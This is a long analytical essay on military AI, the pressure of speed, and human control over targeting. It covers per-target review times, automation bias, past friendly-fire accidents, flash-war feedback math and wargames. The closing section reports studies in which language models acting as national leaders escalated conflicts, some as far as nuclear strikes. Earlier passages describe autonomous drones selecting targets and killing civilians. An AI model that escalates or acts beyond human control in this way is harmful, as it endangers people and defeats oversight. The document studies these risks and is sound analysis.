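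Rivals have the technical means to remove human approval. Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that a country could already convert a remotely controlled drone to fire when a simple program recognised a pattern, though they conceded that such crude weapons might not survive against a professional force. But a rival also has to gain from removing people, and Scharre thinks the best decisions at present come from people and machines working together. Work worried that machines alone might beat this combination through speed, even if they made worse decisions. That is plausible for a dogfight but less so for a campaign, where a force that decides badly can spend weeks bombing the wrong targets.

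Armed forces also fail to adopt technology that would help them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives the example of Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. Research suggests that the delay in adopting the newer rifles hurt the Union army. Even in a long war, competition may take years to overcome a commander's distrust of a new weapon.

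### Promises nobody can check

The premise about verification is the strongest of the four. Altmann and Sauer point out that the difference between a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one may be little more than a checkbox on a screen, so the two can look identical from outside. No state would willingly let a rival inspect its weapons' software, and if one did, it could change the software back within minutes of the inspectors leaving. Horowitz, who disagrees with Altmann and Sauer about much else, told the Texas National Security Review that he has doubted for years that verifiable arms control is possible for AI in nuclear systems.

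The difficulty of checking software also weakens one reason for delegating. A state might automate a weapon to make a threat more believable, because a leader who has given up control can't back down. Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* recounts Horowitz's thought experiment about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which American ships blockaded the island. In his version, the ships carry autonomous weapons programmed to fire on any Soviet vessel that crosses the line. If Moscow knew this, it alone would choose between peace and war, and the blockade might deter it more strongly. But Washington would have to convince the Soviets that the weapons really were autonomous, and they might suspect a bluff. The United States would then risk an accidental shot and gain little deterrence.

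### Reliable weapons and leaders in control

Horowitz's main objection is that armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to keep their options open. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he points to the strict tests that modern forces run on their equipment. The difficulty of validating AI is already a major obstacle to its adoption in the American military. He also cites the political scientist Dan Reiter, who argues that leaders want to control whether a conflict escalates. Neither dictators nor elected leaders want to end up in a war they did not choose.

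Concern about reliability lowers the payoff of 4 that a state gets from automating alone, and the desire for control raises the payoff from keeping human review. If both effects are large enough, there is no dilemma. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* similarly argues that, in the most extreme case, no government is likely to let machines decide on a nuclear launch, partly because developers have so little data to train them on and adversaries might find ways to fool them.

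On reliability, Scharre argues that armed forces tolerate many accidents. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the force. Scharre also cites the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to meet its schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Four crashes during development killed 30 people in all, and the Pentagon continued the programme. The case shows that an institution can skimp on tests even when it wants a machine that works. It is weaker evidence that leaders would tolerate a weapon that might start a war, because the crashes killed American troops and gave no foreign government a reason to retaliate.

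A frightened state also cares less about keeping control, as Horowitz himself points out. A leader who expects the enemy's opening attack to kill him or cut him off from his forces has little control left to protect, and may prefer an automatic response to none. Horowitz therefore expects the temptation to automate to be greatest in countries that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack, such as North Korea and possibly Pakistan. These states resemble the player in the game who gets 0 for being slow.

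This exception may include Russia and China. Horowitz told the Texas National Security Review that both have worried for decades about an American strike on their leadership. If they too feel insecure, his reassurance applies fully only to the United States and perhaps to Britain and France. He adds that the desire for control seems to have prevailed so far, even among governments with reason to be afraid.

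Autocrats have another motive besides speed. A fighter squadron needs armed pilots, and a dictator may fear that they will turn on him. With robotic aircraft, a few loyalists could run the squadron from a command post. But as Horowitz acknowledges, an autocrat who wants to centralise power may also be reluctant to hand any of it to a machine. Replacing the pilots but having a loyalist approve each attack would address both concerns, so an autocracy could automate a great deal without delegating the decision to fire.

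### Policy in Washington, Beijing and Moscow

The Department of War (2026) set out the American position in an AI strategy that Hegseth sent to senior leaders on 9 January, ordering the armed forces to become "AI-first". Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth calls military AI a race and writes that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which in AI research usually means getting a system to do what its makers or users intend. The strategy requires suppliers to deliver new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The Department of the Air Force has since built its own AI strategy on the "Speed Wins" priority, according to the US Space Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military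 dominance*.

Most of this concerns how fast the department develops and fields AI, rather than the speed of decisions in battle. But one of the seven leading projects covers battle and is developing AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth does not require commanders either to remove human approval or to keep it. American officers often say that a person must stay in the loop, but 80,000 Hours quotes Scharre as saying that this is not official policy. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy did promise to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

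The strategy nevertheless weakens Horowitz's case that testing will keep unreliable systems out of service. Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the areas where policies block rapid fielding, and tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. A force that fields a new model every few months has less time to find out how each one fails. Hegseth may still be right that the old process was too slow, and Horowitz also thinks the Pentagon has taken too long to expand its use of AI that has proved effective.

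Hegseth's language could also affect what rivals expect. Scharre advised governments in 2021 not to talk of an "AI arms race", because such talk might encourage others to cut corners on testing. Hegseth uses the phrase in the strategy, so a Chinese planner who reads it has little reason to assume that the United States will hold back.

To illustrate Chinese thinking about speed, Scharre cites a 2016 article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College. Some Chinese scholars have discussed a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions. The idea resembles Allen and Husain's hyperwar, but an officer's article describing such a future does not show that China has adopted it as doctrine or is planning for it. Xi Jinping endorsed one restraint in November 2024, when he agreed with President Biden that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear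 weapons. The White House described the agreement in only a couple of sentences, and it did not cover conventional weapons.

Russia has made no comparable commitment that Horowitz knows of. He says fragmentary evidence suggests that Moscow is also sceptical of letting machines decide on a nuclear launch. Its weapons projects suggest otherwise. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system for passing on launch orders, and in 2018 Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear warhead.

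American officials have tended to expect the worst of Russia and China. The National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress, predicted in 2021 that both countries would probably field AI systems with less rigorous testing than American ones. The forecast came from a rival and may be wrong. But in the version of the game with accidents, a government will automate if it thinks its rival is less than two-thirds likely to show restraint, even if the rival had intended to keep its officers in charge.

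## Human control when review time is short

A government that wants to keep its officers in charge of strikes also has to give them enough time to review each one. An officer who approves 80 strikes an hour has formal authority over all of them but, on average, only 45 seconds to notice a problem with each.

### Approval and effective control

The difference between having a person in, on or out of the loop matters most when time runs out. If an officer in the loop has not decided by then, the weapon does not fire, but if a supervisor on the loop has not decided, it fires anyway. People out of the loop can control the weapon only through limits they set beforehand, such as an area, a time window or a list of permitted targets. A crew that is formally on the loop can be out of it in practice. For example, sailors can switch a Phalanx off, but they may not be able to stop a particular shot.

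These labels describe who gives permission, but a person can give permission without having effective control. Effective control requires information that does not come only from the machine's recommendation, time to examine it, enough competence to recognise an error, and the power to refuse. Having more of one does not make up for lacking another. An extra hour does not help an officer who can see only the same outdated file as the software. An officer with a fresh photograph and ten minutes to study it may still approve a bad strike if the commander judges staff by how many targets they clear.

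### The American rule

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to control each shot. Human judgment can mean deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so a commander who activates it in a chosen area may have met the requirement.

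American officials left "appropriate" vague on purpose, arguing in 2018 that no fixed level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not make clear what level is appropriate or who decides. The directive's testing rules are more specific, requiring developers to show that a weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended and, if it cannot, breaks off or asks for more instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need.

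Officials sometimes describe the rule as stricter than it is. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive does not require a human in the loop.

The directive also exempts cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. A targeting platform such as Maven seems to fall outside it, because Maven makes recommendations and a person orders the strike. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and directs weapons. This would cover some of the software the directive leaves out, but only where no operator intervenes. Software would remain outside their definition even if an officer accepted one of its recommendations every 45 seconds.

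On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, about three months after the deadline. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can monitor and correct. Senator Ruben Gallego worried that faster adoption would take priority. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked what would protect troops and allies if a rapid revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

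Congress may settle some of this. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee approved a draft law in June. The draft would require a way for operators to supervise and stop these systems, as well as records of how the systems selected targets. The House draft leaves more to the Pentagon. The Senate draft relies heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

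Oversight inside the Pentagon is also thin. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, questioned officials from ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that helps teach the department's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. Meanwhile, the Pentagon plans for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin initial operations by October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

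### Seconds per target

The average time available for review is simple to calculate:

*time per target = reviewers on duty × length of period ÷ number of targets*

| Targets | Reviewers on duty | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 80 an hour | 1 | 45 seconds |
| 1,000 a day | 1 | 86 seconds |
| 1,000 a day | 20 | about 29 minutes |

The last row assumes that 20 people are reviewing targets at all times, which takes 60 people on eight-hour shifts. With only 20 reviewers in total, about seven would be on duty at a time, and each target would get a little under 10 minutes. That is still far more than 86 seconds, so the time available per target depends on staffing as much as on tempo.

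The figure of 80 targets an hour seems to come from a February 2024 Bloomberg news report, which quoted a targeting officer in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. He estimated that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. The figure was not measured in an exercise or in combat, and it was not an official goal. The corps' goal, which CSET described later that year in a study of its exercises, was to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. If a targeting cell of 20 people divided those decisions evenly, each person would have to make one every 72 seconds.

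The figure of 1,000 targets struck on the first day of the Iran war comes from real combat, but planners had prepared many of those strikes long before. The 86 seconds per target in the table, which is 24 hours divided by 1,000, therefore does not measure how long anyone spent on each target. It comes closer to describing the time available for targets that appear during the day, which nobody can review in advance.

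A sensible reviewer would divide the time unevenly. Someone with 1,000 targets to check in a day could spend 30 seconds on each of the 900 that look simple, leaving almost 10 minutes for each of the other 100. This works only if the dangerous mistakes are among the 100. A building that intelligence files have wrongly listed as part of a military base for years will probably look simple, so the mistake would get only a 30-second check.

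The best-known figure for review time in combat comes from Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli military used a system called Gospel to recommend buildings as targets and one called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) notes that Lavender reportedly produced a database of some 37,000 potential human targets. An anonymous intelligence officer told +972 Magazine, which broke the story in 2024, that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. Sources told the magazine that they knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli military disputes this account. It denied using AI to identify militants, described the database as a tool for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently.

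If the account is accurate, the enemy's speed did not force reviews to be so short. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Checking each for half an hour would take 18,500 hours, which 58 officers could complete in 40 eight-hour days. That is a substantial commitment, but a modern army could probably spare the officers. Some suspects would move in the meantime, and commanders might want to strike them quickly, but officers could have checked whether each name belonged on the list before anyone found the person.

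### How people respond to machine advice

More time helps only if people use it to check the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges as part of a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right but sometimes missed an event or recommended the wrong action. All the students could see the gauges, which were always correct.

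When the aid failed to mention an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students working without one. When it gave a wrong recommendation, its users followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it. These results show that people can overlook correct information in front of them, but the percentages don't transfer to war because the participants were students in a laboratory, not trained targeting officers.

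In a follow-up experiment the next year, Skitka and her colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events and to follow bad advice. A second reviewer may therefore add less protection than a commander expects, especially if both reviewers rely on the same screen. Training people specifically about automation bias made them less likely to follow bad advice, but no better at noticing what the aid had missed.

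Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied the problem in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After making a first choice, many participants received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

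One plausible explanation is that beginners learn what a system can do before they learn where it fails. A two-hour introduction could then turn a sceptical officer into an overconfident one, and correcting this might take much more experience. But Horowitz and Kahn measured knowledge that people already had and did not assign anyone to a course, so something else about these people may explain the pattern. Their participants were also ordinary adults with nothing at stake. A force therefore can't assume that every additional hour of training will reduce the bias. It has to test whether its officers catch wrong recommendations.

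The systems also change over time. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes how users at first expect more from a technology than it can deliver, and later believe it works less well than it does. He wants trust to match performance, which is harder when performance depends on conditions. Military Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are old for this technology, and the current version may be much better. But an officer who learned when to doubt the 2024 version would have to learn again for its successor.

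### The Patriot shootings and the USS Vincennes

Two cases from before the current wave of AI are better documented publicly than the recent ones. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew had about one minute to decide and believed they were under attack. The board identified several faults besides the shortage of time. The system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad for the threat Iraq posed. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew lacked the wider air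 picture. Their training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Nobody seems to have intended to fire on the F/A-18. In *Army of None*, Scharre recounts that the system displayed a false missile track and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. Because the battery was in automatic mode, readying the launchers was enough for it to fire. A 2005 US Defense Science Board review found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army trained crews to trust the software. The crews were on the loop, but they lacked some of the information and competence they needed to overrule the software. Speed made the false classification and the false track deadly but did not cause them.

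On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its captain had less than four minutes to identify the approaching aircraft. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

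Navy investigators attributed the misreading to stress and to a scenario the crew had already accepted. An operator had linked the aircraft to a code used by Iranian F-14 fighters, probably after picking up a signal from a military plane on the ground at the same airport. Poor design contributed, because the large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to compare successive altitude readings during a gunfight. David Carlson, the captain of a nearby American frigate, later wrote that he had judged the same aircraft not to be a threat. He was under less pressure, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that the time available did not make the mistake inevitable.

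People believed incorrect software output about the Tornado, while the Vincennes crew misread accurate data. Merely requiring human approval would not reliably have prevented either accident. Showing the airliner's climb clearly would have helped the Vincennes crew even with no extra time.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The strike killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them children under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The building had once been inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images show a wall separating them by 2016.

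Much of what else is known comes from leaks. According to Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school*, a US military investigation preliminarily found American forces responsible, and officers had reportedly created the strike coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data that still listed the school as part of the base. Reuters (2026) reported in March that nobody had explained how the old data came to be used. AP (2026) reported in July that, more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released its findings.

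Three sources told CNN that before the Minab school strike, officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays their account and adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets. If so, the software prompted people to check the intelligence and they did not. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blame people rather than AI. Public information showed a school at the site, but reviewers with outdated files had little reason to suspect a mistake unless they compared old and new satellite images.

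Bad data and a failure to verify it therefore explain the strike better than a rushed final approval does. A reviewer with 29 minutes could have read the old file carefully and still approved the strike. Speed may still have mattered earlier, if officials skipped checks because they had too many targets to prepare before the war. An official quoted by Egypt Independent traced the failures back years, through several layers of possible missteps. The wall had stood for about a decade, so the military had plenty of time to find the error but apparently never did. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on such old intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

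### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a nearby wall and exploded, killing three civilians. Ukrainian commanders and specialists who examined wreckage concluded that people had sent the drone to the area and its software had chosen the exact target, probably propane tanks. The New York Times reported their findings in August, and Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* sets out the evidence.

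The Times's reporters saw two similar drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. Both contained a small commercial Nvidia computer, and neither had antennas for remote control. The missing antennas alone are weak evidence of autonomous targeting, since a drone without them can follow a programmed route. Investigators found stronger evidence in an unencrypted module, which held terrain images and code for recognising objects such as propane tanks. That makes autonomous targeting likely, but most of the analysis comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. Bondar told the Times that the attack would be the first documented case of its kind to kill civilians if investigators' findings hold up.

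Speed does little to explain why Russia would remove the operator, since a petrol station does not move and an operator could have studied it for days. The more likely reason is that Ukrainian jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes a related Russian drone that navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs, probably because jamming has made satellite navigation unreliable. Removing the operator solves the communications problem, but it leaves nobody able to call off the attack when people run past the target.

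People who made decisions before launch also bear some of the responsibility. If the investigators are right, someone trained the software to look for propane tanks and someone else sent the weapon to a petrol station in a city. A navigation or guidance error may explain why it hit the wall, but even a perfect hit on the tanks could have killed people nearby.

Ukraine has tested similar technology. According to *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*, an article by the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said a fully autonomous system had attacked fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea without killing any civilians. Nobody has published enough about the tests to check this claim. If it is true, the choice of where to send the drones and what they could attack may have protected civilians more than anything the software did after launch.

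## Escalation between automated systems

If an autonomous drone attacks a site defended by autonomous guns, the machines can exchange fire before anyone on either side knows that a fight has started. The worst version of this is a flash war, a hypothetical rapid escalation in which automated systems react to one another before people can intervene. The name comes from the flash crash, a sudden collapse in market prices that trading programs cause or deepen. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Scharre compared the two and warned that accidents could send conflicts out of control.

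A flash war requires four things:

- **Automated action on both sides.** If officers on one side approve every shot, the exchange can go no faster than they do.
- **Responses that strengthen one another.** Each attack has to provoke an answer strong enough to make the next attack bigger.
- **Cycles shorter than human intervention.** The systems have to complete several rounds in the time people need to notice the fight, understand it and stop it.
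- **Serious effects.** Two drones that destroy each other over an empty sea have not started a war, however quickly they did it.

As of December 2026, there is no publicly documented flash war. The Patriot shootings of 2003 were not one, because the aircraft did not fire back and no cycle of escalation followed. Governments keep many cyber operations secret, so a fast exchange between programs may have gone unreported. An exchange with effects as serious as those of a war would be much harder to hide.

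### How fast feedback grows

Suppose that two automated forces are fighting and that an exchange consists of one attack and the answer to it. Each exchange makes the fighting 1.2 times as intense as before. After *n* exchanges,

*force in use = starting force × 1.2ⁿ*

The number of exchanges that fit into five minutes then makes a large difference:

| Length of one exchange | Exchanges in five minutes | Force after five minutes |
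|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 10 | 6.2 times the start |
| 100 seconds | 3 | 1.7 times the start |
| 5 minutes | 1 | 1.2 times the start |

Each side responds to any single attack with the same force in both rows, but responds sooner in the top row. If an officer needed three minutes to work out what was happening and order a halt, the fighting would be three times as intense by then in the fast case. In the slow case, the officer could step in before the first exchange was over.

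The factor of 1.2 matters as much as the speed, and it depends on how both sides respond. Suppose side A always answers with 1.5 times the force it has just received, while side B answers with only 0.8 times. A sends 10 drones, B replies with 8, and A then sends 12. The fighting grows by a fifth per exchange even though B always sends fewer drones than A just did. If B instead answers with 0.6 times the force, the sequence runs 10, 6, 9, and after ten exchanges A is sending fewer than four drones. Faster machines would end that fight sooner. Speed therefore accelerates escalation or de-escalation, depending on how the two sides respond, and one side's restraint can stop a spiral if it goes far enough and that side can absorb more damage than it inflicts.

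Real forces also run out of munitions. If A opens with 10 drones and the fighting grows by the same factor of 1.2 with each exchange, A is launching 62 at a time after ten exchanges and has used more than 320. If A has only 100 drones, it has almost none left after five exchanges, or two and a half minutes. By then its volleys are only two and a half times as big as the first.

Flight time also limits the number of exchanges. The faster missile in the earlier example took 50 seconds to reach its ship. If each side waits for a missile to land before answering, an attack and its answer take 100 seconds, which gives the middle row of the table. With a ballistic missile that flies for 10 minutes, not even one exchange fits into five minutes. But if both sides set their systems to fire as soon as they detect a launch, they could empty their launchers while the first missiles are still in the air.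 The feedback is most dangerous at short range, between forces with large stocks of small weapons set to fire on warning.

### The crash of May 2010

The usual evidence that automated systems can behave this way comes from finance. On 6 May 2010 American share prices, already down for the day, fell another 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate futures and shares in the United States.

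At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual-fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies. The company used a program set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds, were among the first buyers. The blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains that the selling raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster.

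By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the buy orders waiting in the market had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. The exchange's computers then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 they had nearly returned to their level before the drop. Prices of individual shares swung more widely, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40.

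The fund's program could not have done this by itself. It sold only 9 of every 100 contracts traded, so for its sales alone to keep volume growing, other traders would have had to pass each contract on more than ten times. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, objected to the focus on this one seller, pointing out that the fund accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes and made more than half of its sales while prices were rising again. CME Group had an interest in defending its market, but its figures fit the explanation that many programs and traders together contributed to the fall.

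*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines every trade in the contract over four days. It finds that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. These firms and the other short-term middlemen never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not absorb 75,000. The crash therefore did not require a malfunction. Programs can produce a result that none of their owners wants even when each works roughly as intended. This is a problem for an armed force that relies on testing, because however thoroughly it tests its own systems, it cannot test them against the enemy's.

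### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a software malfunction cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. According to the regulator's account (SEC 2013), staff had incorrectly installed new code in the software that sent the firm's orders to the market. This set off a defective function that the firm no longer used but had never removed. The software could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. It sent over 4 million orders, roughly 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

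Knight's program malfunctioned on its own, not in a feedback loop with a rival's, so the case is more useful as evidence about human intervention. Forty-five minutes is plenty of time to switch off a computer, but people first need to find out what is wrong, and that can take far longer than pressing a button. An internal system had sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Knight also had no control that compared the orders going out with those coming in. A supervisor of an automated weapon who has an off switch but cannot tell clearly what is happening in the fight would be in a similar position.

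### Trading halts and the lack of a referee

The five-second halt in E-mini trading in 2010 was automatic. CME Group's software stops all trades in a contract when it detects a chain of automatic orders that would push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points either way. During the pause, traders can still enter, change or cancel orders, and the market then reopens with an auction. Few people can think through a crisis in five seconds, so the pause mainly served to break the chain of trades and let buyers' orders build up.

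Regulators later added slower halts. Within weeks of the crash, exchanges proposed a five-minute pause for any share in the index that moved more than 10 per cent in five minutes, as the SEC told Congress. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* sets out the present rule, which gives each share a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If a share with an average price of $100 and a 5 per cent band falls to $95 and does not recover within 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes, which is long enough for a person to look for a cause.

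Scharre bases his warning on the lack of such fail-safes on battlefields. An exchange handles both sides of every trade, so it can stop everyone at once, and traders must accept its rules to use it. It can also undo some of the damage. After the 2010 crash, exchanges cancelled trades made at prices 60 per cent or more away from earlier ones, which affected 286 securities by an early SEC count. Armed forces cannot reverse a missile strike. Two of them might agree beforehand on some equivalent of a halt, but each would depend on the other to obey it, and the winning side would have a reason not to.

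In other ways, the comparison with the 2010 flash crash makes flash war look more likely than it is. Trading programs operate in the same market all day and receive the same prices almost instantly, whereas hostile forces are usually out of range of each other. Another difference is that buyers who withdrew made the crash worse, whereas a force that stops shooting normally calms a fight.

Burgess Laird, an analyst at RAND, writes in Russia Matters' *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that autonomous weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat an enemy's pause as a chance to attack harder, even if the enemy meant it as an opening for talks. In the drone example, B's cut from 0.8 to 0.6 stopped the spiral only because A's programming stayed the same. If A's weapons treated the smaller reply as weakness and raised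 their response from 1.5 to 2 times the size of B's, the fighting would again grow by a fifth per exchange.

Finance therefore shows that interacting programs can act faster than the people in charge of them can respond. It provides little evidence of how often military systems would do so, because the 2010 market had thousands of participants in constant contact, while a war at machine speed would begin between two forces that had probably never fought each other.

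### RAND's wargame with thinking machines

Researchers have tried to fill that gap with games. Yuna Huh Wong and her colleagues at RAND ran the main experiment that directly concerns speed, a game for their report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). They set it in a future in which China dominates its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and every country has AI and autonomous systems. Wong says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

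In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Wong says the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. Her team had speculated beforehand that robots might destroy one another without anyone caring much, but the fighting went on to kill people, and she says it became "a different game" when the first humans died.

The players also changed how autonomous their systems were to show how committed they were. Outside a game, a rival usually could not see such a change. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. Laird raises a similar concern, but he contributed to the report, so his essay is not independent support for it.

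RAND called the work exploratory, and a single scenario cannot show how likely this kind of escalation is. The game also involved no real autonomous weapons, so the outcome depended partly on how the designers assumed such weapons would behave. If they assumed that machines would respond to force with greater force, the machines' speed was bound to look dangerous. The game is still good evidence that experienced people can overlook this kind of escalation.

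Another game, by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, examined how an exchange might begin. Its expert players considered encounters between American and Chinese uncrewed ships and aircraft, for which the current rules of the road are ambiguous or don't apply. According to Breaking Defense, they concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for these vehicles even if China refused to, or agreed to them and then broke them. This fits the calculation above, in which one side's restraint can be worthwhile if there is enough of it.

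### Language models as national leaders

The experiments with language models test strategic choices, not speed. In these games nothing happens until every player has moved, so no country can gain by moving sooner, however quickly a model writes its answer. The experiments can show whether models tend to answer force with greater force, which determines whether a fast exchange grows or dies out.

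Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran the study that started most of this work. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes its design. In each run, one model played all eight simulated countries, which spent 14 simulated days choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The study tested five models in a neutral starting situation, an invasion and a cyberattack. Every model escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and in a few cases to nuclear weapons, and none had reduced the overall tension by the end. GPT-4-Base, the only model that its developer had not trained on human ratings of its answers, had the worst results. All five models are now obsolete, so the study doesn't show how current systems behave.

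Elbaum and Panter, of the Council on Foreign Relations, asked whether a user without technical skill could reduce the escalation. They reran the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which they expected to be hard to restrain. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace negotiations to 60 for nuclear escalation. They ran each version of the game ten times.

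The changes tested included adjusting the temperature (which controls how random a model's word choices are) and adding fewer than 50 words to the instructions.

| Version of the game | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
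| Instruction to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

A short summary of research on escalation helped much less, reducing the score by 8 per cent. With the instruction to think about de-escalation, the simulated countries took no nuclear actions. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results do show that a model's aggression in such a game depends heavily on its instructions and settings. But the countries still escalated over the 14 days in every version, though to a lesser degree, and the researchers tested only one model. A user could presumably also make a model more aggressive by adding a sentence to its instructions.

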